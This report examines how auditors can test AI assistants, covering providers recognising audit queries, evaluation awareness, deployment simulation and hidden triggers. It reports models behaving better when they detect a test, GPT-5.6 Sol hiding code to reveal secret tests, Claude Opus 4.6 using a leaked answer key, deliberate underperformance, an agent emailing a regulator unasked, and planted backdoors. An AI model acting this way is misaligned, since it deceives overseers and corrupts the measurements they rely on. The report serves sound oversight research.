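In the opinion article *Fade to grey*, Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) argue that auditors can't get useful guarantees without further assumptions about the system they are testing. But every assumption gives the provider something else to manipulate, so Le Merrer and Tredan want assumptions that the law can enforce, for example by giving auditors access to data on the provider's servers.

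Undisclosed testing relies on the assumption that the provider can't tell the auditor's queries from anyone else's. If it recognises a share r of them and answers those safely, it hides failures just as a faulty scorer would, and the upper limit after m clean queries becomes

3 / (m × (1 − r))

For the institute's 1,000 clean queries, the limit rises from 0.3% to 3% if the provider recognises 90% of them, and there is no limit if it recognises them all.

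A provider is more likely to recognise a test account than a single test question, and recognising an account affects every query from it. Suppose the provider recognises half of all test accounts. An institute with one account has a 50% chance of seeing only the compliant model. If it has 20 accounts and the provider recognises each independently, that chance is about one in a million. Accounts that resemble one another aren't independent, because a provider that notices one may notice them all.

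The institute can test for special treatment by sending half its random questions from an account the provider knows about and half from accounts it doesn't. Suppose it finds no failures among 500 disclosed queries and eight among 500 undisclosed ones. If the provider treats both alike, the chance that all eight failures would come from the undisclosed accounts is about 0.4%. Equal results are weaker evidence that there is no special treatment, since the provider may have recognised both halves as part of the audit.

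Comparing special access with ordinary access is useful even when nobody suspects deceit, because the two often differ. Godinot describes researchers who found that TikTok's research interface omitted some videos that were on its website and greatly understated engagement with other videos.

Invented users may not get the same results as real ones. Le Merrer and Tredan point out that YouTube's recommender uses thousands of inputs, and an auditor's fake accounts reproduce only a fraction of them. An assistant that remembers months of conversations may likewise treat a new account differently from an old one.

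Secrecy also conflicts with fair procedure. Providers need to know the rules they have to meet, and an audit that nobody can examine is hard to challenge. The institute could publish its topics, scoring rules and thresholds beforehand, and keep the questions and accounts secret until the audit is over.

### Users' records

People who use the assistant already have records of how it treats them. Godinot describes asking users for their data as the easiest case for an auditor, though privacy concerns often prevent it. Records that users kept themselves are valuable because the provider gave those answers before anyone selected them for an audit.

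Suppose volunteers supply 2,000 medicine conversations, 20 of which contain a dangerous dose, and the institute finds none in its own 1,000. If the two sets had the same failure rate, each of the 20 failures would have had a one-in-three chance of being in the institute's set, and the chance that none were would be about 0.03%.

The difference may still have an innocent cause. People are more likely to donate a conversation that went badly, the provider may have updated the model in the meantime, and the volunteers may have asked harder questions. Sending the volunteers' questions again from the institute's account controls for their difficulty, but not for which conversations people chose to donate. If people donated only conversations in which the assistant happened to make a mistake, it would do better on the second attempt even if the provider treated everyone alike. The institute should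 therefore recruit volunteers before they have the conversations, and record every conversation.

Records from the provider are much weaker evidence, because the provider can choose which ones to release. Le Merrer and Tredan describe earlier work in which a company with an unfair system publishes a selection of its data that looks fair. Even an auditor that knows the true distribution of the data can't distinguish this selection from an honest sample.

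### Commitment to a fixed model

A provider could also commit to a model before the institute draws its questions. As long as it can't serve any other model, the version space contains a single model and the model family's capacity no longer matters. The limit from 299 clean answers holds again.

A provider can commit to a model by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the model's weights that would almost certainly change if any weight did. The provider then attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it. The proof does not reveal the weights. Godinot and colleagues favour certificates of this general kind because the provider does most of the computation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider cryptographic methods more intrusive and technically restrictive, and note that they have yet to be adopted.

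If only the auditor receives proofs, the provider can still serve a different model to its users. So ordinary users need proofs too, though not all of them have to check the proofs. If 1% of answers come from a different model, checking 299 randomly chosen answers gives a 95% chance of catching at least one of them.

The commitment also has to cover the rest of the configuration, such as the system prompt and the filters. Each update needs a new commitment and new questions. A commitment does not protect against a model that itself recognises tests, because the same fixed weights could produce careful answers during tests and careless ones at other times.

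## Do the results hold if the model can tell a test from real use?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model with this ability may still answer as it would in real use. Its answers may or may not mention that it could be in a test, and if they do change, they may become safer or more dangerous. The institute needs to know whether the answers change, but much of the published evidence is about whether models recognize tests or mention them, which is easier to measure.

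### Can models recognise a test?

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. The researchers used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and invents the results of any software the tested model runs. They modified Petri to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

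To test how realistic the simulation was, models compared two transcripts at a time, one from AISI staff using Claude Code and one from the simulation, and had to say which was the test. When both showed ordinary coding work, most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the simulated task offered a chance to sabotage research, the models could usually pick it out, often explaining that its situation was more sensitive than the one in the real transcript. A better simulation can remove suspiciously convenient tools, but models may still recognize a test because the situation is unusual.

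Standard tests are much easier to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts from six groups of tests and from real ChatGPT conversations. The model labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each test group as tests, and 5.4% of the real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

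Smaller models depend on such clues even more. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 37 open-weight models 500 conversations, some from tests and some from real use. They measured the chance that a model rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study, and 24 of the 37 beat guessing. The researchers then varied format and purpose separately, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and several models that had previously done well did no better than guessing, because they had been recognising the format.

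A bare question about the maximum dose of paracetamol therefore looks like a test to many models, no matter who sends it. The institute's long message from a worried parent is more likely to pass as real use.

### Silence is not evidence of unawareness

In AISI's sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test 26.5% of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3% of the time with it. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so 12.7% and 17.1% of the time. But when AISI asked directly, Opus was slightly better than Sonnet at telling tests from real use. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI couldn't read its reasoning.

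Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can look for signs that it recognizes a test, even when its text doesn't show this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones by their activations in all the models it examined. But in each of the six models tested for signs of awareness in their responses, more than 93.9% of responses contained none. The classifier may partly have been detecting format, since its real prompts came from public chat logs. Nayan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that classifiers trained on benchmark questions and chat messages mostly learn to tell the two formats apart. But their own classifiers still worked after rewrites that left the models' stated judgments worse than chance.

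Anthropic makes similar measurements for its system cards. It reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of unofficial notes on the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, breaks the results down by turn. In 6.5% of turns only the activations suggested awareness, in 0.8% only the text did, and in 0.3% both did. The model therefore did not mention a test in about 96% of the turns with clear internal signs. The internal method also missed cases, finding no clear sign in almost three quarters of the turns in which the model mentioned a test.

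*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the rate at which a model spontaneously mentions being tested as a lower bound on its awareness. Asking a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test probably gives something closer to an upper bound, because the question prompts the model to look for clues. If the medicine assistant never mentions a test in 1,000 responses, the lower bound is about zero, and the institute learns almost nothing from it.

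### Does recognition change the answers?

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the quantity an auditor would like to know. For a given behaviour, it is

ED = P(test) − P(deployment)

where P(test) is how often the behaviour occurs in test-like conditions and P(deployment) is how often it occurs on the same tasks in conditions like real use.

They prove that an average over both conditions can't reveal this difference. Suppose one assistant never gives a dangerous dose in reply to exam-style questions but gives one in reply to 2% of ordinary messages. Another gives one in reply to 1% of each kind. If the institute sends 500 questions of each kind and reports one average, both assistants have an expected failure rate of 1%, although the first gives its users dangerous doses twice as often.

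The institute can estimate the difference by writing each question as both an exam question and an ordinary message, then scoring the answers by the same rule. Suppose it finds 2 dangerous answers among 500 exam-style questions and 12 among 500 ordinary messages. If the style made no difference, ordinary messages would produce 12 or more of the 14 dangerous answers about 0.6% of the time. As with disclosed and undisclosed accounts, equal counts would be harder to interpret.

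Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an outside researcher gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) reports a larger study of ten models, mostly older. On average, each followed a rule between 5 and 50 percentage points more often when the prompt suggested that someone might be monitoring its answers.

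In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic says that directly suppressing the internal signals made the model modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful system prompts and misuse, with little effect elsewhere. Anthropic gives two possible explanations. Claude Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than in tests. Or considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would consider this in real conversations too.

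OpenAI found a difference in the opposite direction. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), two OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with roughly matching cases from real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed what the test was measuring. They succeeded in 22.8% of attempts where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers didn't control what each model guessed, so some of this gap may come from differences between the cases.

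Nayan and colleagues also found that such cues don't shift behavior in a single direction. Adding a line to 200 harmful requests that said a grader would assess the response lowered models' average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%. Saying instead that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points for one model, Qwen2-7B. An auditor therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a standard margin to every failure rate.

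Developers could measure the effect for each model, but they don't always publish it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2. The model's system card reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, the card gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

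### Which conclusions still stand?

One dangerous answer proves that the assistant can give one, even if it detected signs of a test. A failure rate is weaker evidence, because it describes only the conditions in which the institute measured it. If the institute has good reason to think the assistant is more careful in tests, it can treat the measured rate as a lower limit on the rate in real use.

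A difference between a model's behavior in tests and in use can reverse a verdict that depends on a threshold. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes (secretly works against its instructions) in 5% of tests, and the developer claims a rate of at most 10% in use. If other evidence suggests that testing lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is about 25%, and the claim is false. When nobody can estimate the difference, Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend recording the claim as undetermined.

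### When a model games the scoring

A model can also exploit the way a test is scored. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

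METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about a task's secret tests. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. The estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
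|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if the auditor counts cheating as failure, 50% if they leave out those four tasks, and 70% if they count cheating as success. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's 50% time horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second, and within it under the third.

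None of these rules shows what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting every attempt as a failure assumes the model would have failed all of those tasks. Leaving the attempts out assumes those tasks were no harder or easier than the rest. In METR's case, leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

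The better remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. Anthropic did this for some questions in BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and used the answer key. When Anthropic later corrected one set of results, it found 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. After Anthropic blocked the leaks, the model still got eight of the 11 right. Counting all 11 as failures would have understated the model's ability, though only slightly, since the correction lowered the overall score from 86.81% to 86.57%. By contrast, cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol affected enough of the important tasks to decide the result.

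METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because more serious problems would probably have shown up too. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed much better behaved, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A model can also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that it would probably be unable to catch the model doing this covertly.

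### Making simulated tests more realistic

If a test looks exactly like real use, the model has no basis for treating it differently. Ahlqvist and colleagues measure how close a simulation comes to real use by giving the tested model one simulated and one real transcript and asking which is more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated one half the time.

An improved version of Petri spends more computation on each step. The model running the simulation drafts several versions of its next message or tool result. A copy of the tested model criticises them and picks the one that looks most like real use. The table shows how often the tested model picked the simulated transcript as the more realistic one.

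| Tested model | Ordinary Petri | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four models could still usually identify the simulation. AISI's better result came from ordinary coding tasks, whereas these simulations were designed to provoke misconduct.

The more realistic simulations also provoked different misconduct. In the ordinary version, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator after finding evidence of wrongdoing. It did this less in the realistic version, which rarely put it under such obvious pressure to act. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused many openly harmful requests, but went along with harm more often when it was part of routine work or built up gradually. An auditor who used only the ordinary version would have overestimated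 how often GPT-5.5 takes drastic steps and missed Sonnet 4.6's tendency to go along with less obvious harm.

But as the simulation became more realistic, it drifted further from the situation the auditor had asked for. Making a simulation look ordinary tends to exclude unusual events, which may be what the test was meant to examine.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI start from real situations instead of inventing them. Before a new model is released, they use their method, deployment simulation, to estimate how it will behave once deployed.

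1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a scoring procedure for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of responses that it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same scoring to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

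If the medicine assistant's provider did this, the new model would get the same rambling questions from parents as the old one, in the same proportions. The method doesn't show how users would have replied to the new model's answers, but in early experiments, simulating further turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four versions of GPT-5. They left out business customers, conversations with attachments and users who hadn't agreed to this use of their data. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. GPT-5 scored the conversations using fixed instructions.

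The replayed conversations did not look much like tests to GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues measured how often the model recognised a test, mentioned one in its reasoning, or reasoned about how it would be graded. In the replayed conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. In OpenAI's standard alignment tests, the model reasoned about grading or oversight more than 500 times as often as in real use.

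### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues mainly compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. They looked at cases in which the real rate of some misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of these cases, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

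These percentages are 12 and 7 cases out of 13. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties in which neither model produced any extremist content in response to them. Nobody could have picked out the 13 cases beforehand, because the real rates are needed to know which cases had changed so much. Across all 27 comparable cases, deployment simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

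Williams and colleagues also compared forecast and real rates for 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for deployment simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

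Deployment simulation did better than the "no change" forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. The table gives the p-values from three versions of the analysis. A low value is evidence that deployment simulation was the better forecast.

| Version of the analysis | Against "no change" | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
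| April 2026, revised before the researchers saw the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after they saw the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

One of the final corrections fixed a copying error that had made the "no change" forecast look worse than it was. The researchers say the last figure in the table shouldn't count as confirmation, even though it is below 0.05. None of the forecasts made before the release gave significant evidence for the method.

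The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a calculation while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's real rate was 11.0, so a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of only about three.

Most of this error arose because the simulation didn't run the model exactly as the live service did. The forecast was still badly wrong when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live service, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the main difference, but they haven't yet shown that this improves the forecast for a new release.

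Calculator hacking also provides the only evidence that the method can find new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers showed after that model's release that their automated search would have found it beforehand, though the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. They conclude that no new misbehaviour occurs in more than about 3 responses per 100,000, but this assumes that the search detects anything that occurs at least ten times.

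OpenAI chose the conversations, ran the models and provided the model that scored the responses. That model scored both the simulated and the real responses, so comparing the scores can't reveal mistakes it makes on both. If it missed half of all fabricated facts, the forecast could match the measured rate while the true rate was twice as high. An outside auditor could check for such mistakes by having people score a random sample of the simulated and the real responses.

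### What outsiders can do with public conversations

The institute doesn't have the provider's logs, but it could start from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. Their WildChat forecasts differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

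An outsider usually can't read the model's private reasoning either, and some kinds of misbehaviour are hard to recognise without it. For those kinds, the average error was a factor of 3.1 without the reasoning and 2.5 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

WildChat may give better results for OpenAI's models than for others, because its conversations came from people using ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Nobody has shown that it works as well for another company's assistant, or for agents that run software and edit files.

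Having too few queries is a more immediate problem for the institute. The misbehaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked in GPT-5.4 occurred between about 2 and 322 times per 100,000 responses. In 1,000 replayed conversations, the institute would expect about three cases of the most common misbehaviour and probably none of the rarest. It could still use WildChat to write better tests by copying how real people phrase questions about medicines.

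### Why high-stakes situations are hard to sample

Replaying real conversations can't show how a model behaves in situations those conversations don't contain. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including. The same limit applies to any clean set of results. They suggest importance sampling, but that helps only if risky conversations are already in the logs. If a new model can control hospital equipment and the old one couldn't, no earlier conversation will show what the new model does with that control.

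Agents present another difficulty because their next step depends on files, websites and other software. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the auditor wants to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the results of the agent's actions, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past results and read-only access to network services. With these resources, GPT-5.4 could no longer tell the simulated continuations from the real ones. It mistook the simulated one for real 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources.

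A later model may detect signs of a test that GPT-5.4 missed. According to Infobae, OpenAI has since warned that inconsistent tool results can reveal even a simulation built from real conversations, and that each generation of models is better at detecting these inconsistencies.

For the most serious risks, auditors still have to invent the situation. Like a hostile search, such a test can't show how often the model fails in real use. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports that OpenAI states the same limit for its own automated searches for failures, whose results also depend on the access and resources OpenAI gives them. Auditors can't rely on good behaviour in invented situations either. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

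Souly and colleagues offer a partial defence of invented tests. If a model suspects a test because the task itself is so sensitive, it should be just as suspicious of that task in real use, and behave the same way. AISI's models committed no sabotage in any of its scenarios, so on this argument they wouldn't in real research either, at least on similar tasks. But the argument works only if the suspicion comes from the task alone and is as strong in real use. A model that did sensitive research every day would also see real colleagues, real files and the results of its earlier work, and might come to doubt it was being tested. AISI couldn't check this against real cases, because models probably weren't yet doing this kind of work.

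## Which failures can no choice of tests reveal?

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about a machine by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs, without seeing its internal states. Each input moves the machine from its current state to another, and the state determines the output.

Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify such a machine if the experimenter doesn't know the maximum number of states it could have. Suppose a machine has answered 1,000 inputs. A different machine could give the same 1,000 answers while counting the inputs, then change its behavior at input 1,001. It would need extra states to keep count, but the experimenter can't rule them out. A longer experiment doesn't help, because another machine could count further.

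Knowing a limit on the number of states a machine can have helps in principle, because if a machine has n states and two of them differ in behavior, some sequence of at most n − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. But that sequence can be hard to find, as Moore illustrates with a combination lock. A lock that has ten symbols, opens after the right six in a row, and returns to the start after a mistake has only seven states, and six inputs are enough to tell it from a box that never opens. But there are a million possible codes, so an experimenter who tries 1,000 of them has a 0.1% chance of opening the lock.

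If the lock clicked after each correct symbol, adaptive testing would work well, because the experimenter could find the symbols one at a time in at most 60 tries. On a silent lock, a failed attempt rules out one code and gives no hint about the others, as in the institute's search for one faulty medicine among 64.

Moore also found that an experiment can destroy the information it was meant to reveal. He built a four-state machine in which, for any two starting states, some experiment can tell them apart. But no single run always reveals the starting state, because whichever input comes first erases the difference between two of the states. An assistant with account-level checks may behave similarly. An alarming question might show how the provider treats new accounts, but afterwards the account would be flagged. An experimenter with several identical copies of the machine can run each experiment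 on a fresh one. The institute could do the same with several new accounts.

### Conversations as combinations

A conversation with an assistant is a little like a code entered one message at a time, and a new conversation takes the auditor back to the start. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) treats a language model as a machine with a finite number of states that moves between them at random. The state is the text the model can currently read. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) puts the number of states at about T^K for a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens. Most of those texts are gibberish, so the paper estimates the number of meaningful ones at about

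T × b^(K−1)

where b is the number of tokens that could sensibly come next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and ten sensible continuations at each point, a text of 20 tokens has about 10^100 possible forms, of which about 10^24 make sense. Moore's limit on the number of states therefore exists, but it is no use to an auditor. Trying all the sensible texts at a billion a second would take more than 30 million years.

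Some failures that depend on several turns are much easier to find than a code. Gemma-3-27B-it, an open model from Google, starts to express what looks like distress when it keeps failing to solve a puzzle. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), 34.2% of its responses scored at least 5 for frustration by the fifth turn. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the behavior becomes apparent only after multiple turns, so an auditor who opens a new conversation for every question would miss it. But if about a third of long, frustrating conversations produce it, ten such conversations have a 98% chance of showing it at least once. The frustration also builds gradually, so an auditor can notice early signs and follow them up.

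People who plant triggers on purpose can get closer to a silent lock, for example by requiring several words at once or by spreading the trigger over several turns. *Lethe* (2025) describes both methods.

### Two models with the same answers

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly a hidden trigger can mislead an auditor. The argument compares a model that is always safe with one that misbehaves when a message contains the trigger and otherwise gives exactly the same answers.

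If none of the auditor's queries contains the trigger, the two models produce the same record. Any method of estimating risk from that record must give the same estimate for both. Since the true risks differ, the estimate is wrong for at least one of them.

Four quantities determine the size of the error:

- m is the number of queries.
- ε is the share of test queries that contain the trigger.
- δ is the share of real queries that contain it.
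- L is the extra harm the unsafe model does, on average, when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1.

If the unsafe model gives a dangerous dose whenever the input contains the trigger, and only then, L is 1 and the model's failure rate in real use is δ. The safe model's failure rate is zero.

Srivastava first considers a passive auditor, who draws queries at random from a fixed test distribution. The chance that all m queries miss the trigger is (1 − ε)^m. For at least one of the two models, the auditor's average error is then no smaller than

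(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The 4 in the bound's denominator could be a 2. When every query misses, the auditor's best guess is any risk between 0 and δL, which gives an average error of δL/2 across the two models. The proof loses a factor of two because it counts the error as zero whenever the estimate is closer to the true model's risk than to the other model's.

Suppose the institute sends 1,000 queries, the trigger appears in one test query in 100,000 and in one real query in ten, and L is 1. The bound is about 0.025. The unsafe assistant would give a dangerous answer in a million of its 10 million daily medicine conversations, but the institute would have a 99% chance of seeing no failures.

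An adaptive auditor can send any message it likes, so a trigger that is merely absent from the standard tests isn't safe from it. To defeat this auditor, Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible messages. Every new message then has the same chance ε of setting it off, whatever the auditor has learned from earlier answers. With m queries, the auditor's chance of finding the trigger is at most mε, and the bound on its error becomes

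(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this is about 0.0000025, or one ten-thousandth of the passive figure.

| | Passive auditor | Adaptive auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting the trigger in 1,000 queries | 0.995% | at most 1% |
| Lower bound on average error | 0.025 | 0.0000025 |
| The same error in answers per day | 250,000 | 25 |

Choosing the queries barely improves the chance of finding a scattered trigger. The error is smaller only because missing this trigger matters much less. The adaptive bound is at most L/(16m) for any ε, which is about 0.00006 for 1,000 queries. The institute's clean sample from real use already could not rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, so the adaptive bound gives it little more to worry about.

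The paper is a single-author preprint, and it doesn't show that any auditor can get its error as low as these bounds. Its extension to triggers that work only some of the time is inconsistent for adaptive auditors, because the formula gives zero where it should reproduce the main result.

### Where the large error comes from

According to the abstract, no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk from such models while the expected number of trigger hits stays small. The large error comes from drawing the tests from one distribution when users draw their questions from another. The theorems don't support the claim that an auditor free to choose any test might still be wrong by 0.025, although the abstract could easily be read that way.

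A randomly scattered trigger can't produce this gap. If each possible message has probability ε of containing the trigger, then on average a fraction ε of real messages will contain it, whatever users write. The unsafe model is hard to catch, but it also rarely does harm. Srivastava states this plainly in the body of the paper but gives it only half a sentence in the abstract.

The paper's examples of a large gap are mistakes in sampling. One is a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather and sold to someone who lives where it snows. Another is a language model tested on few toxic messages and then used by people who write little else. Nobody has hidden anything in either case. An auditor can choose to test the car in snow, or sample real journeys from the buyer's region, which will include snow even if the auditor hasn't thought of it. If the institute drew its queries from real use,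 ε would rise to δ, or 10%, and 29 queries would give a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

A large gap can survive an auditor who can choose any test only if something supplies the trigger to real users and keeps it from the auditor. Srivastava calls this privileged information. For example, the provider's app could attach a secret code to every message, and the assistant could misbehave only when the code is present. All real messages would then contain the trigger, but none of the institute's would if it tested through the API. The institute could get around this by using the app like any other customer, but it would have more difficulty with a trigger that depends on something only established users have, such as months of account history.

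A model that detects tests is a related case, because any sign of real use can serve as the trigger. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3 built to behave differently when it detects explicit signs of testing. Standard black-box audits couldn't distinguish it from an aligned model. The paper concludes that sending more queries in a setting the model detects as a test can't, in general, settle how it behaves elsewhere. In Srivastava's terms, those queries have an ε of zero, so a million of them reveal no more about that behavior than ten would, and the auditor has to change the setting to learn anything about it.

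Cryptography can make privileged information impossible to guess. Srivastava proves, under a standard but unproven cryptographic assumption, that a model can misbehave on every real query while no auditor with realistic computing power and only black-box access can tell it from a safe one noticeably better than chance. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already shown in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient black-box test can find. For some simple kinds of model, even an auditor with all the weights can't detect it. Both results are about deliberately rigged models and give no reason to think that ordinary training produces such triggers by accident.

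### Abilities a model keeps to itself

When an auditor tests for a dangerous ability, a competent answer is evidence that the model has it, but the model may decline to give one. Suppose the auditor wants to show that an assistant doesn't know how to make a nerve agent. An assistant that does know can answer every question exactly as one that doesn't would.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that tests of behavior can show that a model has at least some level of ability, but can't set an upper limit unless the model cooperates. A model can imitate a weaker one perfectly if it notices every difference the auditor can notice. If it misses one, exhaustive testing will eventually expose it. On this account, prompting the model harder doesn't help, but a more perceptive auditor might. The paper predicts that giving the auditor more computing time can make such concealment easier to detect,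 but giving the model more won't.

A model that deliberately does badly on a test can give the same answers as a model that lacks the ability. This is the earlier problem of hypotheses that predict the same answers, except that here the model causes the match. A safety argument that relies on poor test results therefore has to give a separate reason to believe that the model was trying.

### How well hidden are triggers in trained models?

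Srivastava's scattered trigger has no meaning, and changing one word of a message that contains it gives a new message that is no more likely than any other to contain it. The triggers that models learn from examples tend to be less precise than this one.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports tests on models with planted trigger words. Other words also set off the harmful behavior, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. This could make it much easier for an auditor to find a word that works. Suppose the institute tries 1,000 random words from a list of 50,000. It has a 2% chance of finding a trigger if only one word on the list works, and a 64% chance of finding at least one if 50 do.

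Software that searches for triggers exploits similar weaknesses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises results for *Trigger in the Haystack*, a scanner from Microsoft. The scanner identified 36 of 41 models with planted triggers that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs a model's output probabilities and internal attention patterns, so the institute couldn't run it on a commercial endpoint.

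*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a detector that needs no information about the trigger or the behavior, though it too needs access to the model. Its designers tested it on a synthetic pool of prompts in 518 groups. They acknowledge that a few groups are close to a trigger, which probably made the task easier.

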